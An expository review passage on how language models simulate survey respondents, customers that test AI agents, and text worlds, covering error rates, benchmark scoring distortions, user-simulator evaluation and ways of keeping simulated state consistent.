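Some measurements suggest that models lean towards agreement. Mooney and colleagues found that opponents agreed more when their instructions told them to take a stance, and that stubborn opponents agreed more than open-minded ones. But their study used pairs of small models, and nobody has shown how much of the consensus in a large simulation comes from this tendency.

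A related problem, too little variation within simulated groups, is better documented. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that it arises because models tend to act like an average person. Of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed, 14 compared their results with real data or earlier findings. All 14 checked the average, but only nine also checked how much the agents varied, and most of those nine found less variation than among people. Too little variation can have serious consequences even when the averages are right. In one survey experiment they describe, ChatGPT's answers were close to the average opinions of real Americans, but statistical analysis of its answers sometimes led to the opposite conclusion from analysis of the real answers.

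An agent that contradicts its own profile is a different problem from a group of agents that are too similar, but drift can turn the first problem into the second. Agents that start with distinct personas become alike if they all drift towards the same average persona. Checking variation only at the start of a simulation would miss this, so researchers need to repeat the check as the conversations go on.

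Simulations can reproduce some group patterns even when the simulated individuals are unrealistic. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated when all residents follow the same simple rule, and a simulation with language models also produced segregation. Other results depend heavily on the set-up. In repeated games where two players can cooperate or betray each other, one study found that models kept forgiving partners who betrayed them no more than 30% of the time, while another found models that never cooperated again after a betrayal. Wu and colleagues suggest that differences in the games, the models or the instructions may explain the conflicting results. They recommend that, when agents vary too little, researchers make claims only about broad group patterns, not about exact proportions or the path of any one simulated person.

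## Simulated users that test AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as cancelling an order in a shop's database. Developers often test one by having a second model play the customer. Like a simulated survey respondent, the simulated customer gets a written brief and may contradict it. These contradictions can distort the agent's score by making a good agent fail or a bad one pass.

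### A customer, an agent and a scoring program

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind from the software company Sierra. In one airline task, the customer is Sophia Silva, who wants to repeat a recent flight from Chicago to Philadelphia and bring a second passenger. She will pay up to $500 and will drop the second passenger only if the price is higher. The model that plays her has instructions to invent nothing and to reveal details only when the agent asks. The agent has the airline's rules, along with tools for searching and changing its records. After the conversation, a program compares the airline's database with the state that the correct actions would have produced.

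If Sophia accepts a $600 fare for two, the agent may book it as she asked, and the program will record a failure. A customer can also help a weak agent pass, for instance by mentioning a detail the agent forgot to ask about.

### Counting the customers' mistakes

To see how often such mistakes happen, Barres and colleagues had two people read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. They called a customer's error critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task and benign otherwise.

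| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

In one critical error, an airline customer was briefed to ask for a human agent if the outbound flight was unavailable, but told the AI agent to look for other flights instead. In another, a retail customer confirmed a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the change.

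Simulated telecom customers made fewer errors, probably because they had less to make up. Each has a simulated phone, a small program with 15 functions for reading its settings and 15 for changing them. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the model playing the customer calls a function and reports the result. If the model then turns airplane mode off, the program records the change, so later answers reflect it.

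The kinds of error changed too. In 32 of the 67 errors in the airline and retail conversations, the customer forgot an instruction or invented or misstated a detail, such as a payment method. In all eight telecom errors, the customer instead ended the conversation by signalling a transfer to a human before the agent had made the transfer. A simple coherence filter could probably prevent this by rejecting the signal until the agent has called the transfer tool.

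The drop in total errors is too large to be chance, but the drop in critical errors, from 19 in 150 conversations to 3 in 50, could be chance. (According to a caption in the paper, telecom had no critical errors, but the table and the text both list three.) The telecom tasks also differ from the others in ways besides the phone. A fairer test would be to give the airline and retail customers tools of their own, which Barres and colleagues have not yet done.

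### What critical errors do to a score

If 12% of simulated retail customers make a critical error, whichever agent they talk to, and the agent then always fails, a perfect agent would score only 88%. GPT-4.1 scored 74% on the retail tasks, so it would have succeeded in 0.74 / 0.88, or about 84%, of the conversations without a critical error. Differences between agents would also shrink to 88% of their size. Two agents that would score 90% and 80% with faultless customers would score about 79% and 70%.

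The effect is larger on measures of reliability. τ²-bench runs each task four times and reports the share of tasks on which all four runs succeed. If critical errors occur at random, a perfect agent will pass all four runs on only 60% of the tasks (0.88^4), and a developer might wrongly conclude that it is erratic. If the errors always occur on the same tasks, the figure stays at 88%.

The hand-labelled counts leave out errors in the agent's favour, because a critical error is by definition one that stops the agent from succeeding. Suppose that in another 5% of conversations, the customer's mistake lets the agent pass whatever it does. An agent with a true success rate of s then scores

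0.05 + 0.83 × s

An agent that should score 90% scores about 80%, and one that should score 10% scores about 13%. Errors in both directions therefore make good and bad agents look more alike.

The same arithmetic can show when user errors are not the main problem. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks with a customer, and about 18 percentage points more when it controlled the phone itself, without a customer. A 6% critical error rate would account for only about three of those points. Most of the rest probably comes from the difficulty of guiding a customer through the steps.

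Scoring mistakes can distort results more than the simulated customer does. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports one in software built on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. τ-bench's scoring function determines the correct result by running the reference solution on the database, and it does not undo the changes afterward. The added software scored each conversation a second time after it had ended, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first. τ-bench's own software is unaffected because it scores each conversation only once.

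### Simulated customers compared with people

A simulated customer can follow the brief perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria the written briefs for 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks and had them chat with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers had already run each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent. They chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design.

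With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This is close to its average with simulated customers, but only because differences in opposite directions partly cancel out. Across the six levels, the human and simulated success rates differed by 15.1 points on average. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, its success rate with people was only 39.0%.

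Part of the first gap comes from how the researchers selected the tasks. An agent that can solve a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row, so the agent would probably have solved some of the "impossible" tasks in further simulated runs. Selection is less likely to explain the second gap. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so further runs on the 60% tasks would be more likely to raise the rate than to lower it to 39%.

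The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The gap was wider among participants aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated customers produced a single success rate for everyone, so they could not have revealed this difference. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were small enough to be chance.

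Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers to see who was at fault. The customer alone caused 40% of the failures in the simulated conversations and 62% in the human ones, while the agent alone caused 49% and 24%, respectively. A developer who relied on simulated customers would therefore spend too much effort on how the agent carries out clear requests and too little on how it handles confused or incomplete ones.

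A coherence filter that removed every departure from the brief would make the simulated customers even less like these participants. Still, the participants were following a brief that someone else had written, and they could misread or forget it. Real customers know what they want to return and why, so they may cause fewer failures than the participants did.

### When the choice of simulator matters less

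The model that plays the customer can also affect the score. In the same study, the same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two newer benchmarks report more stable results.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on everyday chores in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. For example, an agent told to attach a workout note to an email may find two such notes and have to ask which one to send. A model plays the user and is restricted to a short list of questions and answers. It first checks whether the agent's question matches one on the list. If it does, the model paraphrases the listed answer, and otherwise it replies with something like "Please decide it yourself". The researchers reviewed 312 replies and judged only four wrong.

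With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 39.2%, 44.5% or 41.8%, depending on which of three OpenAI models played the user. The standard deviation across the three was 2.2 points, or 1.4 points on a stricter measure that requires success on every variation of a task.

These figures are small, but the highest and lowest success rates still differ by 5.3 points. In the main results, only 2.9 points separate GPT-5.5 from another agent, GLM 5.1, so anyone who tested the two with different simulators could easily get their order wrong. The check also used only one agent, so it can't show whether a ranking of agents would stay the same with a different simulator.

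*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the ranking of agents depends on which model plays the user. Three agents were each run with three different user models, and they finished in the same order each time. Their scores varied by 7.24% on average, or about four points for an agent that scores 55%. On the part of the benchmark that involves a simulated user, the top seven models are within four points of one another. The stable order of three agents is weak evidence that such a close ranking would also hold with a different user model.

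### Why simulators can agree and still be wrong

Even a perfectly stable ranking of agents might not match the one people would produce. In an invented example, agent A succeeds with 70% of users who give precise details and 60% of vague users, while agent B succeeds with 80% and 40%. Three simulators produce mostly precise users, but only half of real users are precise. All three simulators could therefore rank B first, even though A would succeed with more real users (65% compared with 60%).

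| Source of users | Precise users | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Simulator 2 | 95% | 69.5% | 78% |
| Simulator 3 | 90% | 69% | 76% |
| People | 50% | 65% | 60% |

All the simulators rank agent B first, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation below two points, but agent A is better with real users. Comparing more simulators of the same kind would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

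Simulators may well share such habits, just as models from different companies often share mistakes. In the retail study, GPT-4o's simulated customers used polite expressions in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the gap for the groups the simulation matched worst by telling the simulated customers to be less polite. They knew which habit to correct only because they had human conversations for comparison.

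### Planting faults in simulated users

Researchers have developed several ways to score simulated users for realism or consistency. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether those scores detect faults. They started with real sessions in which people worked with agents on things such as web apps, games and designs. For each session, a model wrote a profile of the user's goal, requirements and manner, and a simulated user then replayed the session from that profile with a new agent. The researchers repeated the replays with one of ten faults planted in the simulated user:

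- favouring one particular agent
- staying dissatisfied however good the work is
- approving broken work
- stopping too early
- stating every requirement at the start
- pursuing a different goal
- losing the original requirements
- writing in a different style
- switching language
- fixing the agent's mistakes for it.

A fault counted as caught if at least one of a method's measures reliably scored the faulty replays lower than the normal ones. Of three earlier methods, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six of the ten faults and VISTA caught five. All three missed favouritism, even though it changed the agents' scores and ranks.

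When the researchers combined each method's measures into a single score, simulated users told to approve broken work scored higher than normal ones. Even VISTA's best single measure for this fault ranked a set of such users below a set of normal ones only about 1% of the time. That measure checks whether the user's statements fit what the user is supposed to know. A likely reason for these results is that a user who approves everything says little that could conflict with a profile.

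Normal replays contained some of the same faults. One profile asked for a payment card as an 8K image, but the simulated user dropped that requirement and approved a 1920 × 1080 picture. Another simulated user wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. It called both agents' results perfect, although one agent delivered image files and the other only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere.

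### A replacement with three levels

Zhou and colleagues propose a method that scores simulated users in three ways:

- Agent ranking: a language model labels each of the user's reactions, for instance as acceptance or correction. The method ranks the agents by these reactions and compares the result with a ranking from real users.
- Group behaviour: the method compares simulated and real users as groups, including what they ask for, how much they write, how they react to errors and how much of the information they supply.
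- Individual fidelity: the method checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

The new method caught all ten faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method with many measures has more chances for one of them to fall, and the researchers built this one after seeing what the others missed. A fault can also count as caught when the difference is slight. For simulated users that stopped too early, the normal replay scored higher on the best measure in only 56% of pairs, counting ties as half. The group measures missed this fault. Normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so cutting the conversations short made them look more human.

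The method is also much weaker when only some of the users are faulty. Its best group measure always detected a set in which every user approved broken work, but when only half did, no group measure did better than guessing.

The new method would discard most of the good conversations if it were used to filter them one at a time. The researchers pooled the faults that affect individual fidelity and set the best measure's cut-off so that 5% of the faulty replays passed. At that cut-off, only 10% of the normal replays passed, so the miss rate was 5% and the false-alarm rate was 90%. By the formula for imperfect checkers, such a filter only halves the odds that an accepted conversation is faulty. If a fifth of the conversations were faulty before filtering, about a ninth of the accepted ones would be faulty. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because some normal replays, such as the one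 with the payment card, should be rejected.

It isn't always clear whether a simulated user has departed from its brief. One real user started with no topic for a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history, apparently at the agent's suggestion. The simulated user, talking to a different agent, chose digital mysteries. This was scored as a major change of goal under the new method but received full marks on two earlier measures. A real person who heard different suggestions might also have chosen differently.

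Finally, Zhou and colleagues used their method to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. Each score is out of 100.

| Simulated user | Agent ranking | Group behaviour | Individual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Written profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Written profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
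| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to play users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulators that were most faithful to real users did not produce the best ranking of agents. The test compared nine agents, or 36 pairs. SimulatorArena's simulated users ranked 30 of those pairs in the same order as real users did, and the Sonnet 5 users ranked 26. That difference could be due to chance. Both figures may also be too high, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users. If it mislabels politeness as satisfaction, for example, the error will distort the real and simulated rankings in the same way.

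## Simulated worlds that must keep track of their state

A language model can simulate the environment an agent acts in, as well as the user it serves. The agent writes an action, such as opening a drawer, and the model writes what happens. That text becomes part of the input for the next step. If the model has put a key in the drawer, the key should still be there forty steps later unless somebody has moved it.

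### Whether a text predictor is a simulator

A 2022 essay popularised the idea that ordinary language models are already simulators. On this view, a model that learns to predict text also learns how the situations in the text develop. Given a description of a room and two people, the model can continue the scene token by token, a process called a rollout. The characters are distinct from the model, which can write a competent detective or an incompetent one. Supporters also expected rollouts to become harder to tell apart from the training text as prediction improved.

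*Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* (2023) disputes that last step with an example. Suppose a model's vocabulary includes an extra token that never occurs in the training text. The model gives this token a probability of 1% at every step and, once it has appeared, outputs only that token. On the training text, this flaw raises the loss by only −log₂ 0.99, about 0.015 bits per token. But a rollout of 1,000 tokens is more than 99.99% likely to contain the extra token. Whatever the model outputs after it doesn't affect the training score, because no training text contains that token.

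Another example involves no loss in prediction. Suppose the first 30 tokens of every document are a cryptographic hash (a code computed from the text) of the next 30. Anyone can check that a text matches its hash, but finding a text to match a given hash is practically impossible. The model's own documents would therefore not match their hashes, although every training document does. A model that detected the mismatch could then write nonsense and still have the same training score. This argument applies to every model except a perfect predictor, whose rollouts must have exactly the same distribution as the training text.

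A contradiction may work like the extra token. It is unlikely at any one step, but once it is in the text, the model has to continue from a situation that its training covered poorly. In *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes expects long rollouts to leave the training distribution this way as errors accumulate. She adds that a model may recognise model-written text and start to imitate older models. Often there is also no correct continuation. For example, if a prompt calls for the result of an expensive experiment that nobody has run, the model may predict what a person would have made up.

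One reply was that people who run long simulations usually steer them by discarding poor continuations. When they do, they act as a coherence filter, and the result is weak evidence of what the model would do alone.

### Odd output and other worlds

*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) describes ChatGPT reviewing nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. An honest character should have admitted to never having heard of the film. The post argues that text prediction explains the reviews better than simulation does, because people who haven't seen a film rarely write about it online. A reader replied that the model might be simulating Spock, from *Star Trek*, in a world where the film is real. Since Spock is fictional, it is hard to say which world the model should simulate.

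Almost any false statement except a contradiction can be excused as true in some fictional world. If a review says that a film has no dialogue and then quotes its funniest line, no fictional world could make both true.

A model that contradicts itself may sometimes be accurately simulating a careless reviewer, since human authors contradict themselves too. But it is then simulating a person writing about the world rather than the world itself. An agent looking for a key needs a simulated world in which the key has a definite location, and an accurate imitation of a forgetful author doesn't provide that.

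*Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* also points out that a model predicts from many possible sources at once rather than running a single simulation. Given the start of a news story in which the politician John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub, one model appeared to assign a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Each new sentence should rule out some possibilities. If the text says that Ines is an only child, the model should drop every version of the story in which she has a brother. A contradiction appears when the model still draws on one of those versions.

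### Predicting a single step

Text games make it possible to measure such failures because a program determines what each action does. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, collected 76,369 changes of state from 31 games and tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. The model received an action, the current state as a list of objects and their properties, and, in most tests, the rules of the game. It had to produce the next state, which counted as correct only if it matched the one the game's program produced.

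The researchers separated the direct effects of an action, such as a tap being on after a player turns it on, from changes that then happen without further action, such as the cup in the sink filling with water. GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes correctly, but only 49.7% of the changes that followed. When it had to predict both together, its best score was 59.9%. It handled simple on-or-off properties well and made most of its mistakes on values that require arithmetic, common sense or science, such as a temperature or a camera's aperture. Four of the researchers averaged 80% on a sample where GPT-4 scored 49%, though the sample came from five games on which GPT-4 did especially badly.

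*RLVR-World* (2025) rewarded a model only for exactly correct predictions. Compared with ordinary training on the same examples, this raised accuracy by 34.7 percentage points when the state should stay the same, but by only 8.9 points when it should change.

Changes of state are still difficult for newer models. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven of them the full current state of a simulated system, the agent's request and the code that handles it. Each model had to write the system's reply and list what changed. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.2.

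| Changes to the state | Reply correct | New state correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

With three to six changes, the reply was correct but the state was wrong in at least 68% of the cases. An agent in such a world might read that its order is cancelled and find the order still active ten steps later. The checker would have had nothing to flag when the error occurred, because the reply was correct.

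The drop is probably less dramatic than it looks. The models ran without extended reasoning, and one wrong value made the whole state count as wrong. Some values, such as clock times, can't always be worked out from the information the model received. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with only four billion parameters that got the state right more often than any of the seven models.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) used a more forgiving measure, in which a judge model compared each simulated reply with the real one and gave partial credit on a scale from 0 to 100. The team's own simulator scored 58.7, GPT-5.4 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 56.6. Web searches were the hardest to simulate, with a best score of 37.8. Three judges all rated consistency among the simulators' strongest points and factual accuracy as the weakest.

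### Consistency over a whole rollout

A single-step test starts from a correct state each time, but in a rollout the simulator has to build on its own output. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both. They trained small models on tens of thousands of recorded interactions with each environment and compared them with larger models that saw at most three examples. The table gives the share of single steps that each model predicted exactly.

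| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 56.7% | 79.1% |

Seven agents then attempted tasks inside the worlds simulated by the trained Qwen model. The researchers replayed the agents' actions in the real environments to see whether they still worked. The consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they act in the real environments from the start.

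| Environment | Real success | Simulated success | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The ratio compares only success rates, so a ratio of 0.96 doesn't mean that 96% of the rollouts were free of errors. It can even exceed one, as it did for GPT-4.1 in SciWorld (1.07). In TextWorld, the simulator was 70.6% accurate. If every mismatch ruined an attempt, it would get through five steps only about 18% of the time. Yet 91.6% of the replayed attempts succeeded, so most of the mismatches must have been harmless, such as a different wording for the same room.

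The averages also hide large differences between agents. GPT-4o-mini solved every TextWorld task in the simulation, but only 69% of its solutions worked in the real game. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to weak agents taking actions that were rare in the simulator's training data. When they trained a SciWorld simulator on the behaviour of several agents instead of one, GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

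WebShop was the hardest to simulate because its search results are so varied. Starting the simulation with real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to almost 1.

### When errors compound and when they wash out

If a simulator makes an error at 1% of steps and never recovers from one, about 37% of its 100-step rollouts (0.99^100) will stay correct throughout. Wang and colleagues calculate that at 59.9% accuracy per step, fewer than 1% of ten-step rollouts would be correct. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) uses the same formula, pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps, to explain why language models lose coherence over long interactions.

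The formula assumes that one error spoils everything after it. In practice a simulator sometimes returns to the right state. If it goes wrong with probability e at each step and a wrong state recovers with probability r, the share of rollouts in the right state after n steps is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The next table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Chance of recovery per step | Right state after 100 steps | Right state after 1,000 steps |
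|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

Even a modest chance of recovery stops the decline, but it doesn't remove the contradictions. At every recovery rate, about 63% of the 100-step transcripts contain at least one error. If the simulator generates "the drawer is empty" and later "the key was in the drawer all along", the state is right again, but the transcript still contains a contradiction.

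Whether an error persists depends on whether later steps replace the incorrect fact or build on it. If the simulator wrongly turns a lamp on and the agent then switches it off, the error is gone. A bank balance that is €10 too low stays €10 too low, because the simulator calculates each new balance from the last one. Errors compound fastest when they change what the agent does. If the simulator wrongly reports that the front door is locked, the agent may climb out of a window into a part of the world that the simulator simulates less accurately.

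*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) proposes judging a simulated state by whether the agent makes the same decision as it would in the real environment. By that standard, a wrong price can matter a great deal, but a wrong wall colour usually doesn't matter. The standard suits a simulator that trains agents, but it would not count contradictions that don't affect a decision.

Shorter rollouts also limit how much errors build up. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a proof that the gap between an agent's simulated and real results grows at most in proportion to the length of the rollout and the error per step. A developer can start each rollout from a recorded real state and simulate only a few steps. With an error rate of 1% per step, about 90% of ten-step rollouts are free of errors, compared with 37% of 100-step rollouts. However, short rollouts can't show what happens on the hundredth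 step of a plan. Other methods periodically realign the simulation with observed evidence, such as the real search results in WebShop. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), several such methods help but none eliminates the problem.

Errors can also build up within a single step. The reply to a shipping request might list a service, a fee, a depot and an arrival date, which all depend on one another. A model that writes from left to right may generate the fee before the depot that determines it. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) tests models that begin with blanks and fill them in any order, so the arrival date can determine the depot and the depot can determine the fee. Deshpande reports that these models produced more coherent replies than ordinary models several times their size.

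### Agents trained in simulated worlds

Agents can still learn from an imperfect simulation. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) shows that a reasoning model can write realistic replies to an agent without access to the real system, using a description of the tools, the exchange so far and an example of a completed task. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, agents trained on 1,000 simulated successes in SciWorld did as well as agents trained on 1,000 real ones. Deshpande's simulators raised the scores of small agents in unfamiliar environments by up to 47 percentage points, though the typical gain could be much smaller.

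In the Qwen Team's experiments, the quality of the simulator affected how much an agent improved. The team trained the same agent on 4,000 simulated office and computer tasks, separately with two simulators, and tested it on two real benchmarks. With a simulator trained for the purpose, the agent's scores rose from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the first score rose by only 1.3 points and the second didn't improve.

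The simulator's instructions also mattered. In another experiment, the detailed version specified what the hidden databases contained and which difficulties the simulator should create, such as an occasional failed request.

| Real test | Before training | Simulator without detailed instructions | Simulator with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

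The team concludes that a simulator without enough information about its world gives too noisy a training signal. That is plausible, but the detailed instructions both defined the world better and made the practice harder, so the experiment can't separate the benefits of the two.

To train an agent to search the web, the team created 1,000 fictional worlds, such as a smartphone market in 2029. Each had a database of 300 to 500 rows of facts that agreed with one another. Because the facts were made up, the agent couldn't answer from memory, and it couldn't mistake them for real ones later. Its score on real searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6.

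The simulated web gave better practice than the real one partly because it was less realistic. The simulator had instructions to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent learned to open pages and read them, about four times per task instead of 2.5. The agent with the live search engine opened fewer pages as training went on, because real search results often contained the answer. The simulation still had to be consistent, since an agent can't learn to compare sources if the facts change from one page to the next.

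### Keeping the state in a program

The fictional databases are an example of storing the state outside the model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated text worlds, distinguishes worlds in which a language model predicts what happens from worlds that run as program code. The early game AI Dungeon kept its world entirely in generated text, and Wang and colleagues say this gave inconsistent results. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) notes that state is hard to check when it exists only in text. A program can store the state, inspect it and test every change.

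A small ferry world might begin with these variables:

```
time           = 11:30
ferry_departs  = 12:00
ines_location  = "harbour"
ines_money     = 60
```

When Ines buys an €8 ticket and boards, the program checks that she is at the harbour, that it isn't yet noon and that she has at least €8. It then sets her money to 52 and her location to "Orsa". A variable holds one value until the program changes it, so Ines can't be in two places or have two different sums of money, however long the simulation runs.

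*Agent World Model* (2026) builds whole environments in this way. A language model writes the code, which can exceed 3,000 lines, and a database holds the state. Rules in the database can reject impossible changes, such as an order for a customer who doesn't exist. The model can make mistakes in the code, but a mistake in code tends to have the same effect every time it runs, so the world can be wrong and still be consistent, as it would be if the ferry always charged €9 instead of €8.

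This protection works only if the program makes the changes. Liu and colleagues gave the models they tested the correct stored state at every step, so the models had nothing to remember, but they still got most of the changes wrong. If a language model decides how to update the variables, the program will preserve the model's errors.

Variables can also conflict if nobody has written a rule that connects them. Suppose the program also records that the ferry sank on Tuesday. Unless a rule links that event to the timetable, Ines can still board the ferry on Wednesday. The logic solver failed for the same reason when no formula connected taking the ferry with the ferry sailing.

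Most of the remaining contradictions will be in the text around the variables. After Ines pays for her ticket, a language model might write:

> Ines counted her last €54 as the island came into view. Her brother would be waiting on the quay.

The program's stored value is still €52, so the first sentence contradicts it. A checker can catch this more easily than a contradiction in a long story, because it only has to compare the sentence with a short list of current facts. It can still miss some contradictions, such as a statement that Ines spent "almost a fifth" of her money on the ticket. A contradiction about the brother is harder to catch, because the program has no variable for Ines's family. If an earlier passage described her as an only child, only a checker that reads the text itself can find the conflict.

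A developer can add a variable for every fact that comes up, but new facts keep appearing as the story continues. The program could also print facts from fixed templates, such as "You have €52", and prevent the model from writing anything else about money. That removes contradictions about money between the text and the program, but it makes the story duller.
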